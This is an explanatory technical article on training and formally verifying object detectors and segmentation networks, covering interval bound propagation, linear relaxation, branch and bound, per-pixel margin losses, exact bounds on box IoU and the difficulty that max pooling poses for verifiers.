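# Training object detection and segmentation networks so that they can be formally verified

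## Why ordinary perception networks resist proof

Formal verification of a neural network means proving by computation that the network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a camera on a car, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the property might be that the network still marks the pedestrian. Programs called verifiers attempt such proofs automatically. An annual competition has compared them on shared problems since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the latest round.

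Most verification research deals with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Vehicles and aircraft also need networks that locate things, such as object detectors, which draw a box around each object, and segmentation networks, which label every pixel. When engineers train either kind for accuracy alone, a verifier usually can't prove or disprove the property being checked, because it runs out of time or the limits it computes on the output are too loose.

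### What the networks compute

Many detectors, including the SSD and YOLO families, start from a fixed set of reference boxes called anchors. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado et al., 2026) breaks the computation into three steps. First, the network predicts four offsets, a confidence score and class scores for each anchor. A formula then turns the offsets into a box; in YOLOv2, the box's width is the anchor's width times a scale factor times e raised to one of the offsets. Finally, a filter called non-maximum suppression drops boxes with low confidence and, where several boxes overlap, keeps the one with the highest score. The number of boxes therefore varies from image to image. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors robust, also stresses this difference from classification.

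Even a cut-down detector has a large output. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a YOLOv2 problem with images of only 52 by 52 pixels and a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) much smaller than the original's. The network still predicts five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, which makes 845 candidate boxes and 21,125 output numbers.

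A predicted box rarely matches the hand-drawn one exactly, so evaluators score the overlap. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that two regions share divided by the area they jointly cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Mean average precision, the usual accuracy figure for detectors, summarizes how many objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are right, where a box must reach a minimum IoU to count as right. The choice of minimum strongly affects the score. A small YOLOv3 network that Brückner and colleagues trained to find runways scored 98.78% at a minimum IoU of 0.5, but averaged 71.24% over minimums from 0.5 to 0.95.

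A segmentation network computes a score for every class at every pixel and gives each pixel the label with the highest score. It has no boxes or filter, but it is difficult to verify because it produces so many scores. A 128 by 128 pixel image with ten classes has 163,840 of them, and each pixel is a separate classification problem. Evaluators report the share of pixels labeled correctly or the mean IoU, which compares the predicted and true regions of each class and averages over the classes.

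All these figures measure clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases (images, objects or pixels) that the network gets right and that a verifier proves will stay right over the whole set of altered inputs. A case that the verifier cannot prove counts as a failure, even if the network is robust there.

### From a set of images to limits on the output

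The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs that a proof must cover. In the most common version, each pixel value may change by up to ε, independently of the others. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 is one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. For the 52 by 52 colour image above, this set is a box with 8,112 dimensions and 2^8,112 corners, too many for any verifier to check one by one.

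Engineers can instead search the set for an image that the network gets wrong. An attack does this by following the gradient of the network's loss. One such image is enough to rule out a proof, but the attack can fail even when one exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small classifier of handwritten digits and an ε of 0.1. A strong gradient attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, failed to change the network's correct answer, "eight". Exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as "two".

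Verifiers take a different route, bound propagation. They compute, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit on every neuron's value over the whole perturbation set. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest version and keeps just one interval per neuron. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. At the input the centre is the original image and every radius is ε. An affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, changes them as follows:

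μₖ = W μₖ₋₁ + b

rₖ = |W| rₖ₋₁

Here |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. A neuron reaches its maximum when each input with a positive weight is as high as possible and each input with a negative weight is as low as possible, so none of the contributions cancel. Convolutions, fully connected layers and average pooling are all affine, and so is batch normalization after training.

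The units between the affine layers, called ReLUs, output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Since a ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, IBP can apply the ReLU to just the two ends of the interval. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. The proof is complete if the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class.

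The radius also depends on how much of the image feeds into an output. A neuron that reads a 3 by 3 patch of a colour image has 27 inputs, so its radius is ε times the sum of 27 absolute weights. The region of the image that can influence an output is called the output's receptive field, and a wider field lets more altered pixels affect the output.

IBP is fast, but it ignores dependencies between neurons. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng et al., 2018) shows the effect with a network small enough to check by hand. The network has one input z between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which compute z + 2 and 2 − z. Each result passes through a ReLU, and the output is their sum.

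The input has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first hidden neuron has centre 2.5 and radius 0.5, so its interval is 2 to 3. The second has centre 1.5 and the same radius, so its interval is 1 to 2. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Adding them gives centre 4 and radius 1, so IBP bounds the output between 3 and 5.

The true output is (z + 2) + (2 − z), which is 4 for every z. An output of 5 would require z = 1 in the first neuron and z = 0 in the second. IBP allows this impossible combination because, after the first layer, it keeps only the two intervals and not the neurons' shared dependence on z. IBP would therefore fail to prove that the output is at least 3.5, even though it is always 4. A method that carries the expressions z + 2 and 2 − z forward, instead of their numerical ranges, cancels the z and computes the output exactly.

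### Unstable ReLUs and the cost of certainty

In the example both ReLUs had positive inputs throughout. A ReLU whose input keeps one sign over the whole perturbation set is stable, and a verifier can replace it exactly, by the identity if the input is always positive and by zero if it is always negative. Unstable ReLUs, whose input can take either sign, make verification difficult. Loose intervals add to the difficulty because they can include both signs when the input can take only one. In one of Xiao and colleagues' digit classifiers, plain intervals were exact in the first layer and overcounted the unstable units by 1.7% in the second. In the third layer they gave an average of about 70 unstable units, while an exact method found about 32. Detectors and segmentation networks usually have far more than three layers.

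A verifier can handle an unstable ReLU by linear relaxation, which encloses the bent curve of the unit between straight lines. Suppose the input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

The verifier can use either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x as the lower bound. Brückner and colleagues show that y ≥ 0 leaves the smaller error when u is smaller than the absolute value of l, and that y ≥ x does otherwise. They prove this for the leaky ReLU, a variant used in YOLOv3 that scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, and the plain ReLU is a special case. With l = −1 and u = 3, the relaxation allows an output of 0.75 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. Each unstable unit adds some error of this kind.

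Unlike intervals, the straight lines can be substituted backwards through the network until the verifier has a limit on the output written directly in terms of the pixels. Opposite terms cancel along the way, as z did in the example, so the limit is tighter, but finding it takes more computation. It can still be much looser than the true limit. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image for small digit classifiers and compared it with what relaxation methods could guarantee. When pixels could change independently, the best guarantee covered less than half of the true distance.

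Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem at an unstable ReLU into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative. Within each case that unit is exactly linear, so the limits computed from it tighten. The verifier drops every case it can prove and splits the others again. Tjeng and colleagues represent the two cases of each unstable unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1, and leave the splitting to a general-purpose optimization solver. A verifier can also split the range of the input, but Brückner and colleagues note that this suits problems with few input dimensions, which rules out most sets of images.

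With n unstable units there can be up to 2^n cases, or about a million for twenty units. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice a good verifier settles most cases early, especially when the initial limits are tight. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on this approach, running linear relaxation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound loop.

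A verification run can end in a proof, a counterexample (an image in the set on which the property fails), or a timeout that leaves the question open. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it would always find a proof or a counterexample. Completeness matters less under a time limit, because a complete verifier that stops early also leaves cases open. The competition awards ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, but deducts 150 for a wrong result, because a false answer is much worse than no answer.

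Verification of an ordinary detector tends to time out as the perturbation set grows. Brückner and colleagues trained a small YOLOv3 for accuracy, with its usual max-pooling layers, and tried to verify it on 50 runway images, each 64 by 64 pixels, that it handled correctly. They verified all 50 for the smallest contrast change, a strength of 0.01. At 0.3 they verified 6, and the other 44 ran out of time, with a mean of 1,751 seconds per image. A contrast change shifts all pixels together, so it covers a far narrower set of perturbations than independent changes at every pixel. Each image also contained only one runway.

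In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) certify practical YOLO networks, including the step that filters overlapping detections, by accepting a probabilistic guarantee instead of a full proof. Brückner and colleagues object that the resulting certificates are unsound even for small models.

### Why size does not decide the difficulty

Classifier experiments by Tjeng and colleagues suggest that something other than the number of neurons causes the timeouts. The researchers verified several networks for handwritten digits at an ε of 0.1 and recorded, for each, the average number of ReLUs that their verifier could not show to be stable. They also counted how many wrong labels the verifier could rule out before the main search began.

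| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Wrong labels ruled out | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s |
| One hidden layer, certified | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 s |

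The first two networks have the same architecture and differ only in training, but one took nearly 40 times as long to verify as the other. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as either and took about a third as long as the slower one. The slowest network of the five has just 500 ReLUs. It has fewer unstable units than the large network (298 against 312), so the number of unstable units cannot be the whole explanation. The verifier also could not rule out any wrong labels for it in advance. Five networks on one easy dataset can only show a correlation between unstable units and verification time, but the mechanism is clear, because a verifier branches only on units it cannot prove stable. Xiao and colleagues write that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

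Of the same two networks, the one with certified training was less accurate on clean images but easier to verify. Certified training minimizes a computed limit on the worst case, and this network had a clean accuracy of 98.11%. Tjeng and colleagues resolved every one of its test images and found a certified accuracy of 95.62%. The network with adversarial training, which learns from images that an attack has altered, had a clean accuracy of 99.04%. Its certified accuracy was only 92.79%, because 3% of the images, about 300 out of 10,000, were still undecided when the 20-minute time limit expired. If all of those were in fact robust, the two networks would be almost equally robust, but less of the second network's robustness would have been proved.

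### Designing the network and the proof together

If training can change verification time by a factor of 40 at a fixed network size, it makes sense to choose the network with the verifier in mind. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) argued for developing both faster verifiers and networks that are easier to verify. Their verifier, Reluplex, had recently proved safety properties of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system's designers had split one large network into a family of small ones because of hardware limits, and this happened to make the proofs easier too.

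Kuper and colleagues drew on such experience to suggest ways of making networks easier to verify. Developers can accept a smaller network, which may be less accurate. They can choose piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs over smooth ones such as sigmoids, and they can prune weights or store them at low precision. In Kuper and colleagues' initial experiments, networks with many narrow layers were easier to verify than those with a few wide ones.

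The paper is a short report on work in progress and gives no measurements for these suggestions. Its general idea has held up better than its particular advice. Kuper and colleagues based their preference for depth on experiments with their own type of solver, but Tjeng and colleagues found that, for methods based on bound propagation, the gap between guarantee and truth widened in deeper networks. Kuper and colleagues also counted max pooling among the piecewise-linear layers that suit verification, but the YOLOv3 timeouts above came from a network full of max-pooling layers.

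Xiao and colleagues called the idea co-design and applied it to training, with an added penalty on unstable ReLUs. It helps to keep three activities apart here. Verification after the fact takes a finished network and leaves its weights alone. The other two change the weights, and both aim at the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any input in the perturbation set can cause. Computing that loss exactly at every training step would be far too slow, so each method works with a substitute:

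loss on images found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from proven limits

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst image an attack finds. A low loss is encouraging, but the attack may have missed a worse image. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, or an approximation of that bound. If the value is a true upper bound and is low, the worst-case loss must also be low, and the calculation of the bound can serve as the proof.

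Gowal and colleagues compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training on a reduced version of ImageNet, a classification dataset with 1,000 classes, at an ε of 1/255. An attack succeeded against the ordinary network on every test image, so that network had no robustness to prove. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on about 30% of images, but this resistance did not lead to a useful guarantee when they tried to verify the network after training. Training against interval limits gave a certified accuracy of 6.13%, but clean accuracy fell from 51.16% to 15.96%. They used only IBP for these proofs because a complete verifier was too slow at this scale, and a tighter method might have proved something about the adversarially trained network.

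Much less evidence is available for detectors. *LipSSD* describes one early case, in which Nirala and Sarkar modified a runway detector based on YOLOv2 and used IBP to train and certify it on image crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

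## Turning a requirement on boxes or pixels into something that can be bounded

A verifier can only check conditions on the numbers that a network outputs, so engineers first have to rewrite a requirement such as "the car still sees the pedestrian" as quantities that must stay above a threshold for every image in the perturbation set. The verifier then computes a lower bound on each quantity, and a training loss can push these bounds up if they have useful gradients. The choice of formula matters because two formulas that agree on every image can give very different bounds over a set of images.

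### The margin at each pixel

A segmentation network labels pixel p correctly if the score of the true class t is higher than the score of every other class j. With y(p, t) and y(p, j) for these scores, the margins

m(p, j) = y(p, t) − y(p, j)

must all be positive. A 128 by 128 image with ten classes has nine margins per pixel, or 147,456 in total.

The obvious way to bound a margin is to take the lowest possible score of the true class and subtract the highest possible score of the other class. But both scores depend on the same features, and a change that lowers one may lower the other too. It is better to bound the difference itself. The last layer of a segmentation network is usually affine, so the true class has the score wₜ·h + bₜ, where h holds the features at that pixel, and class j has a score of the same form. The subtraction then merges with the layer:

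m(p, j) = (wₜ − wⱼ)·h + (bₜ − bⱼ)

If h has centre μ and radius r, the interval rule for affine layers gives the lower limit

L(p, j) = (wₜ − wⱼ)·μ + (bₜ − bⱼ) − |wₜ − wⱼ|·r

Bounding the two scores separately would subtract (|wₜ| + |wⱼ|)·r at the end, which is never smaller.

Suppose there is one feature, with a value between 1 and 3, and that its weight is 2 in the "pedestrian" score and 1 in the "road" score. The pedestrian score then lies between 2 and 6 and the road score between 1 and 3. Checking the pixel with these separate ranges fails, because the lowest pedestrian score minus the highest road score is 2 − 3 = −1. But both scores depend on the same feature, so the pedestrian score minus the road score always equals the feature's value. That is at least 1, so the pixel is safe.

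Work on image classifiers uses the same differences. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes IBP as a way to find valid lower bounds on them. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that a continuous classifier is robust if and only if the true worst case of every difference favours the correct class. Stating the property as margins is therefore exact, and any looseness comes from how the verifier bounds them.

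A pixel is certified if L(p, j) is positive for every other class j, and certified pixel accuracy is the share of certified pixels. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the robustness value, which is the share of pixels whose label cannot change. The robustness value is measured against the network's own prediction on the original image, whereas certified pixel accuracy is measured against the true label. A pixel that always gets the same wrong label therefore counts as robust but not as certified.

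The same checks give a lower bound on the IoU for a class. Suppose an image has 1,000 pedestrian pixels, of which 900 are certified, and the verifier cannot rule out the label "pedestrian" at 200 pixels elsewhere. The overlap is then at least 900 pixels and the union is at most 1,200, so the IoU for pedestrians is at least 0.75.

### From margins to a worst-case loss

Certified pixel accuracy is a count, so it does not change when a margin improves slightly, and training needs something smoother. Segmentation networks usually train on cross-entropy, which at one pixel depends only on the margins:

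loss(p) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m(p, j))), summed over all j other than t

The loss falls whenever a margin grows. Replacing each margin with its lower limit therefore gives an upper limit on the loss that any image in the set can cause at that pixel. Mao and colleagues describe this substitution for classifiers, where it is the standard form of certified training. For segmentation, the limits add up over the pixels:

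worst-case loss of the image ≤ Σ ln(1 + Σ exp(−L(p, j))), with the outer sum over pixels

A pixel with two other classes, at limits of 2 and 1, contributes 0.41. If the limit of 1 drops to −1, the pixel contributes 1.35. Any pixel that contributes less than ln 2, about 0.69, is certified, because a single limit of zero or less would add at least 1 inside the logarithm and bring the contribution to at least ln 2. A certified pixel can still contribute more than ln 2. For example, one with nine other classes, all at a limit of 0.1, contributes 2.21.

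A low average can also hide a dangerous failure. A distant pedestrian of 20 by 8 pixels covers about 1% of a 128 by 128 image, so the average loss can be small even if none of those pixels is certified. Engineers can give the pixels of small objects more weight, and the sum is still a valid upper bound on the weighted loss.

### Why separate pixels make a pessimistic total

Adding up the worst case of every pixel can give too pessimistic a bound, because different pixels may reach their worst cases in different images. Suppose the perturbation is a brightness shift s between −1 and 1, and two pixels have margins of 0.5 + s and 0.5 − s. The network misclassifies the first pixel when the image is dark enough and the second when it is bright enough, so neither can be certified and certified pixel accuracy is zero. But the margins always add up to 1, so at least one is positive, and the network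 classifies at least one of the pixels correctly in every image in the set. A verifier can prove this by bounding the sum of the margins, but not if it has only the separate intervals, each from −0.5 to 1.5.

Checking each pixel separately loses nothing when the requirement is that every pixel in a region stays correct, because that requirement holds exactly when each pixel passes its own check. It is pessimistic when the requirement tolerates some errors, such as "at least 90% of the pixels" or "an IoU of at least 0.5", and it also overestimates the worst-case total loss.

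Checking a network's outputs jointly can verify many more images than checking each output separately. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, tested a network that locates 23 points on a parked aircraft, which another program uses to calculate the camera's position and orientation. They converted the permitted error in position and orientation into linear conditions that tie all the points together, then searched for a violation with a mixed-integer solver. They compared this with an earlier method that checks each point on its own. The perturbation set contained every blend of a photograph and a copy with an object pasted beside the aircraft. With a tolerance of 5 degrees in rotation and 2 to 10 metres in position, the joint check verified 196 of 198 images and the separate check verified none. With the tolerance doubled, the joint check verified 199 of 200 images and the separate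 check verified 95.

At a fifth of the 5-degree tolerance, however, the joint check verified only 10 of 97 images, although 86 passed a test with random samples. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to loose bounds on the network's output. The joint check was slightly faster than the separate one in the comparison with 198 images, but took about three times as long when four pasted objects overlapped the aircraft. These results are for keypoints under narrow perturbation sets, so the size of the gain for segmentation could be quite different.

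Probabilistic guarantees have a further problem when each pixel has its own guarantee. The usual way to combine them is to add up each pixel's chance of breaking its guarantee. If that chance is 0.1% for each of 16,384 pixels, the total exceeds 100%, so nothing is guaranteed about the whole image. Hashemi and colleagues instead enclose all the scores in one joint set, which need not be a box, and then read off the interval for each score. Their guarantee applies to images drawn at random from the perturbation set. A formal proof covers every image in that set, so proofs for single pixels can be combined without this problem.

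### What a detector must keep right

For an image with one object, Brückner and colleagues call a detector correct if it outputs exactly one box, gives it the right class with a high enough score, and places it so that it overlaps the true box enough. The verifier must therefore bound a confidence score, a class and a position.

The confidence score is the easiest to bound. Detectors usually compute it by applying the sigmoid, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, to a raw output. IBP handles such functions in the same way as a ReLU (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). A verifier can also skip the sigmoid and check the raw output directly. For example, a minimum confidence of 0.15, the value in Brückner and colleagues' runway experiments, is equivalent to a raw output of at least −1.73. Predicting the class of a box is a classification problem,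 as it is for a pixel, and uses the same margins.

Some benchmarks state the property on the network's raw outputs. In the YOLOv2 problem that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the property holds if at least one box keeps predicting the object with a score above a threshold. This is easy to state, but it leaves out the final filter, which could still remove that box.

Non-maximum suppression filters the network's boxes in rounds. As *Detection as Regression* (2020) describes, each round outputs the top-scoring box and deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, until none are left. The result depends on the order of the scores, and a tiny change in one score can swap the order of two boxes. The filter can also cause a miss when the network has found the object. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identifies cases where a badly placed box with a higher score suppresses a well-placed one.

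Over a perturbation set, the verifier has only an interval for each score. If the score intervals of ten boxes all overlap, the boxes could be ranked in any of 3,628,800 orders, and each order may lead to different deletions. Whether two boxes overlap heavily can also be uncertain, because both can move.

### What the single-object restriction removes

Brückner and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only images with one object and a detector that outputs just its highest-scoring box. This removes the rounds of deletion and the need to match boxes to objects, which would arise with several objects. They justify the change by arguing that the ordinary filter never deletes the highest-scoring box. If the filter gives a correct result, it leaves exactly one box, which must be the highest-scoring one, so a detector that outputs only that box is correct too.

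The converse does not hold. The ordinary filter might leave both the correct box and a false one elsewhere in the image, which would count as an error, while the simplified detector would output only the correct box and pass. This kind of certificate therefore guarantees that the best box stays good, but it does not rule out false boxes. For a car, a false box can matter as much as a missed object, since it can cause needless braking.

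Even with one object, the top-scoring box can change within the perturbation set. If one box has a score between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could score highest. The verifier finds the highest of all the lower limits, here 0.7, and keeps every box whose upper limit reaches it. A third box that never scores above 0.6 is discarded. The proof succeeds if the top score is guaranteed to clear the threshold and all the remaining candidates have the right class and enough overlap with the true box. If only some candidates pass, the verifier splits the problem and tries again.

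This test is sound but pessimistic for the same reason as the pixel total. A candidate may be badly placed only in images where it does not have the top score, and separate intervals cannot show that.

### Limits on the overlap of two boxes

The property constrains a predicted box's position through its IoU with the true box. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of bounding this IoU from intervals on the corner coordinates. The networks it tested output the four coordinates of one box directly, so no top box has to be chosen.

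For example, a true box might have corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10), and a predicted box might match it except that each of its four coordinates is uncertain by ±1. The predicted box measures between 8 and 12 on each side, so its area lies between 64 and 144. Its intersection with the true box measures between 8 and 10 on each side, so the area of the intersection lies between 64 and 100.

The simple method bounds intersection and union separately. The union is the two areas minus the intersection, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, and the IoU is at least 64/180, or about 0.36. This is not enough to prove an IoU of 0.5. The calculation takes its intersection from the smallest possible box and its area from the largest, which no single prediction can combine. (The formula printed by Cohen and colleagues adds the intersection in the denominator where it should subtract it. If their code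 did the same, their results understate the simple method.)

Their exact method relies on the fact that IoU never falls when one coordinate moves towards its true value and the others stay fixed. The lowest IoU must therefore occur with every coordinate at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the largest box has an IoU of 100/144, or 0.69. The smallest box, from (1, 1) to (9, 9), is the worst case. It covers 64 of the true box's 100 units, so the exact minimum is 0.64 and the proof succeeds.

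| | Lower limit on IoU | Proves IoU ≥ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection and union bounded separately | 64/180 ≈ 0.36 | No |
| Worst of the 16 extreme boxes | 64/100 = 0.64 | Yes |

When each pixel in the runway images could change independently by up to 0.0004, about a tenth of an 8-bit step if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the simple method certified 25.0% of boxes and the exact method 97.2%. Both started from the same coordinate intervals, which Cohen and colleagues computed with CROWN, a linear relaxation method. At a limit of 0.0008, they certified 0% and 27.8%. With coordinate intervals from plain IBP, neither method certified any box at any reported noise level. An exact final step cannot make up for loose bounds from earlier layers, and these networks had no certified training to tighten those bounds.

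### IoUCert's change of coordinates

SSD and YOLO detectors output offsets that determine a box's centre, width and height, rather than corner coordinates. Cohen and colleagues' method requires first converting the offset intervals to corner intervals, which loses information.

Suppose the centre of the box lies within 0.5 of (5, 5) and its width and height lie between 9 and 11. Each corner coordinate can still vary by ±1, so the corner method again gives 0.64. But that value comes from a box 8 units wide, which the network cannot predict. The true minimum is 0.81, for a 9 by 9 box inside the true one. If the requirement were an IoU of at least 0.8, only a method that also uses the bounds on width and height would prove it.

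Brückner and colleagues keep this information by expressing the limits on centre and size as conditions on the corners. For the left edge z₀ and the right edge z₂, the example gives

9 ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 11

9 ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ 11

The sum of z₀ and z₂ is twice the horizontal centre of the box, and their difference is its width. Bounds on the sum and difference confine (z₀, z₂) to a tilted square, which lies inside the upright square that separate corner intervals would give. The top and bottom edges are confined to a tilted square in the same way. The offset formulas contain exponentials or sigmoids, but each formula is strictly increasing in its own offset, so the verifier can convert the ends of the offset intervals exactly and does not need to enclose the curves between straight lines.

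The lowest and highest IoU over these regions must lie at one of a few points. The IoU function has no flat spot inside the region, and along each stretch of border it is either constant or has no interior extreme. This leaves places where the border turns or where an edge of the predicted box lines up with an edge of the true one. For the left and right edges there are 13 such points:

- the four corners of the tilted region
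- eight points where its border lines meet the true left or right edge
- the point where both edges match the true box

The top and bottom edges also have 13, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The verifier discards those that break a condition or do not form a valid box, computes the IoU for the rest, and takes the lowest and highest values. The number of combinations does not depend on the network. These bounds are the tightest possible for the given offset intervals, but the intervals treat the four offsets as independent when they all depend on the same pixels.

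Brückner and colleagues also built the corner method into their own verifier to compare it with their new method. On their SSD network, under a brightness change of up to 0.02, the new method's IoU intervals were more than 50% narrower on average, but complete verification hardly benefited. Across the SSD and YOLOv2 tests for which they report a change, verification ranged from 4.8% slower to 5.4% faster in total, and the number of branches fell by at most 14.3%. Each IoU calculation takes longer with the new method, and a narrower interval saves a branch only if it lets the verifier decide a case that the wider interval left undecided.

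Cohen and colleagues achieved their large gain by replacing separate bounds on intersection and union with an exact calculation, without branching afterwards. Brückner and colleagues instead compared two calculations that are both exact for the intervals they start from, within a search that can make up for loose bounds by splitting. Replacing the separate bounds with an exact calculation is clearly worthwhile. The change of coordinates may matter more in training, which must rely on a single pass without branching, but neither paper tests this.

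### Which limits can guide training

A training loss needs a gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. The limits on margins, and on class and confidence for a detector, have a gradient almost everywhere because they consist of multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs. The worst-case cross-entropy also has one almost everywhere. Certified accuracy, the mixed-integer search for keypoints and the branching in a complete verifier do not provide a usable gradient, so they can only be used to evaluate a trained network.

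All three IoU limits have gradients almost everywhere. The exact methods pick the worst of a finite list of boxes, and the gradient comes from that box. But the limit can get stuck at zero. If each corner in the example were uncertain by ±5, the predicted box could shrink to nothing and the lowest IoU would be 0. It would also be 0 at ±6, so the loss would be the same for both even though ±5 is better. Intervals are often this wide early in training. A loss on the largest possible error of each coordinate avoids the problem, since that error shrinks whenever the interval narrows towards the true value.

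The filter has no useful gradient with respect to the order of the scores, but a loss can directly encourage a stable order. It can use the gap between the intended box's score and each other box's score as a margin, which gives 844 margins in the small YOLOv2 network. This is stricter than necessary, because two well-placed boxes can swap ranks without harm.

Cohen and colleagues note that their exact IoU limit takes little enough computation to use in certified training, but leave testing this to future work. Brückner and colleagues trained their SSD detector with its ordinary loss and changed only its pooling layers to make verification easier.

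## Choosing layers and limiting the receptive field

Engineers can make a detector much easier to verify by replacing a few of its layers, without changing how it is trained. Verifiers represent some layers exactly and can only approximate others, so the choice of layers affects how tight the bounds are. The layers also determine how much of the image each output depends on, and so how large a problem the verifier must solve for one box or pixel.

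### Layers that add no error

Here, a layer is exact if a verifier that propagates linear expressions adds no error at that layer. A verifier that uses plain intervals loses the dependencies between neurons even in exact layers.

Convolution is exact. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, show how to pass a whole set of images through it. They write every image in the set as a fixed image c plus a weighted sum of other images:

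x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

The verifier represents the possible inputs to a layer as c plus a weighted sum of the vectors v, where the weights α can take any values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. For a convolution, it applies the layer with its bias to c and without its bias to each v. The constraints on α stay the same, and the result is exactly the set of possible outputs. Average pooling and fully connected layers work the same way.

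Batch normalization rescales each channel. After training, it uses a stored mean μ and variance σ², with learned values γ and β:

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + c₀) + β

The small constant c₀ prevents division by zero. The other values are fixed too, so engineers can fold the layer into the preceding convolution by multiplying the weights by γ/√(σ² + c₀) and adjusting the bias. Folding is exact, but the scaling can still widen the intervals. If γ is 1 and the variance is 0.01, a radius of 0.2 becomes a radius of 2. During training, the mean and variance usually come from the current batch of images, which complicates certified training.

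Segmentation networks shrink the image and then enlarge it. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each value to several positions, and bilinear upsampling averages values with fixed weights, so both are exact. Transposed convolution, which enlarges the image with learned weights, is also exact. Unpooling is not exact, because it puts each value back where an earlier max-pooling layer found it, and that position can change within the perturbation set.

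Skip connections add or append the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Both operations are exact, but interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on the addition. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, a branch computes −0.5x, and the skip connection adds x back. The result is 0.5x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 1, three times as wide, because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x. With linear expressions the terms cancel correctly, although any ReLU in the branch adds its own error.

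### Why max pooling is difficult

Max pooling outputs the largest value in a small window. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a 2 by 2 window contains 3, 2, 0 and an uncertain value 4 + α, where α lies between −2 and 2. Average pooling would output exactly (9 + α)/4 for every α in that range, while max pooling outputs 4 + α when α is at least −1 and 3 otherwise.

An exact verifier has to split the set at α = −1 and follow both parts. In the worst case, every window in the layer multiplies the number of cases by four, so a single-channel layer with 4 by 4 outputs could produce 4^16 cases, or more than four billion.

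To avoid splitting, Tran and colleagues replace the maximum with a new variable that must be at least 3, at least 4 + α, and at most 6. When α is −2, the true maximum is 3, but the new variable can be as high as 6. Ehlers's upper limit in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) is 5 + α in this example. That is exact at α = −2, but at α = 2 it allows values up to 7 when the true maximum is 6.

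A 2 by 2 max pooling window is equivalent to three ReLUs, because it takes three pairwise maximums and each can be written as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Neighbouring features often have similar values, so a small perturbation can change the sign of a − b. Max pooling can therefore add many unstable units that are not included in a count of the network's ReLUs.

Max pooling is easier to handle with interval bound propagation. The maximum never falls when an input rises, so the verifier can bound the output with the largest of the inputs' lower limits and the largest of their upper limits. In the example, this gives the true range, 3 to 6. Max pooling is therefore mainly a problem for linear relaxation and branch and bound, which most successful verifiers use.

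Experiments with image classifiers show the same weakness. *CAPM* (2024) reports results for a small max-pooling network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour images. At an ε of 0.0024, DeepZ verified 1% of images, DeepPoly 25% and PRIMA 26%. The paper's new method verified about as many images as PRIMA in much less time, so better verifiers can make max-pooling networks faster to verify, but the bounds are still loose.

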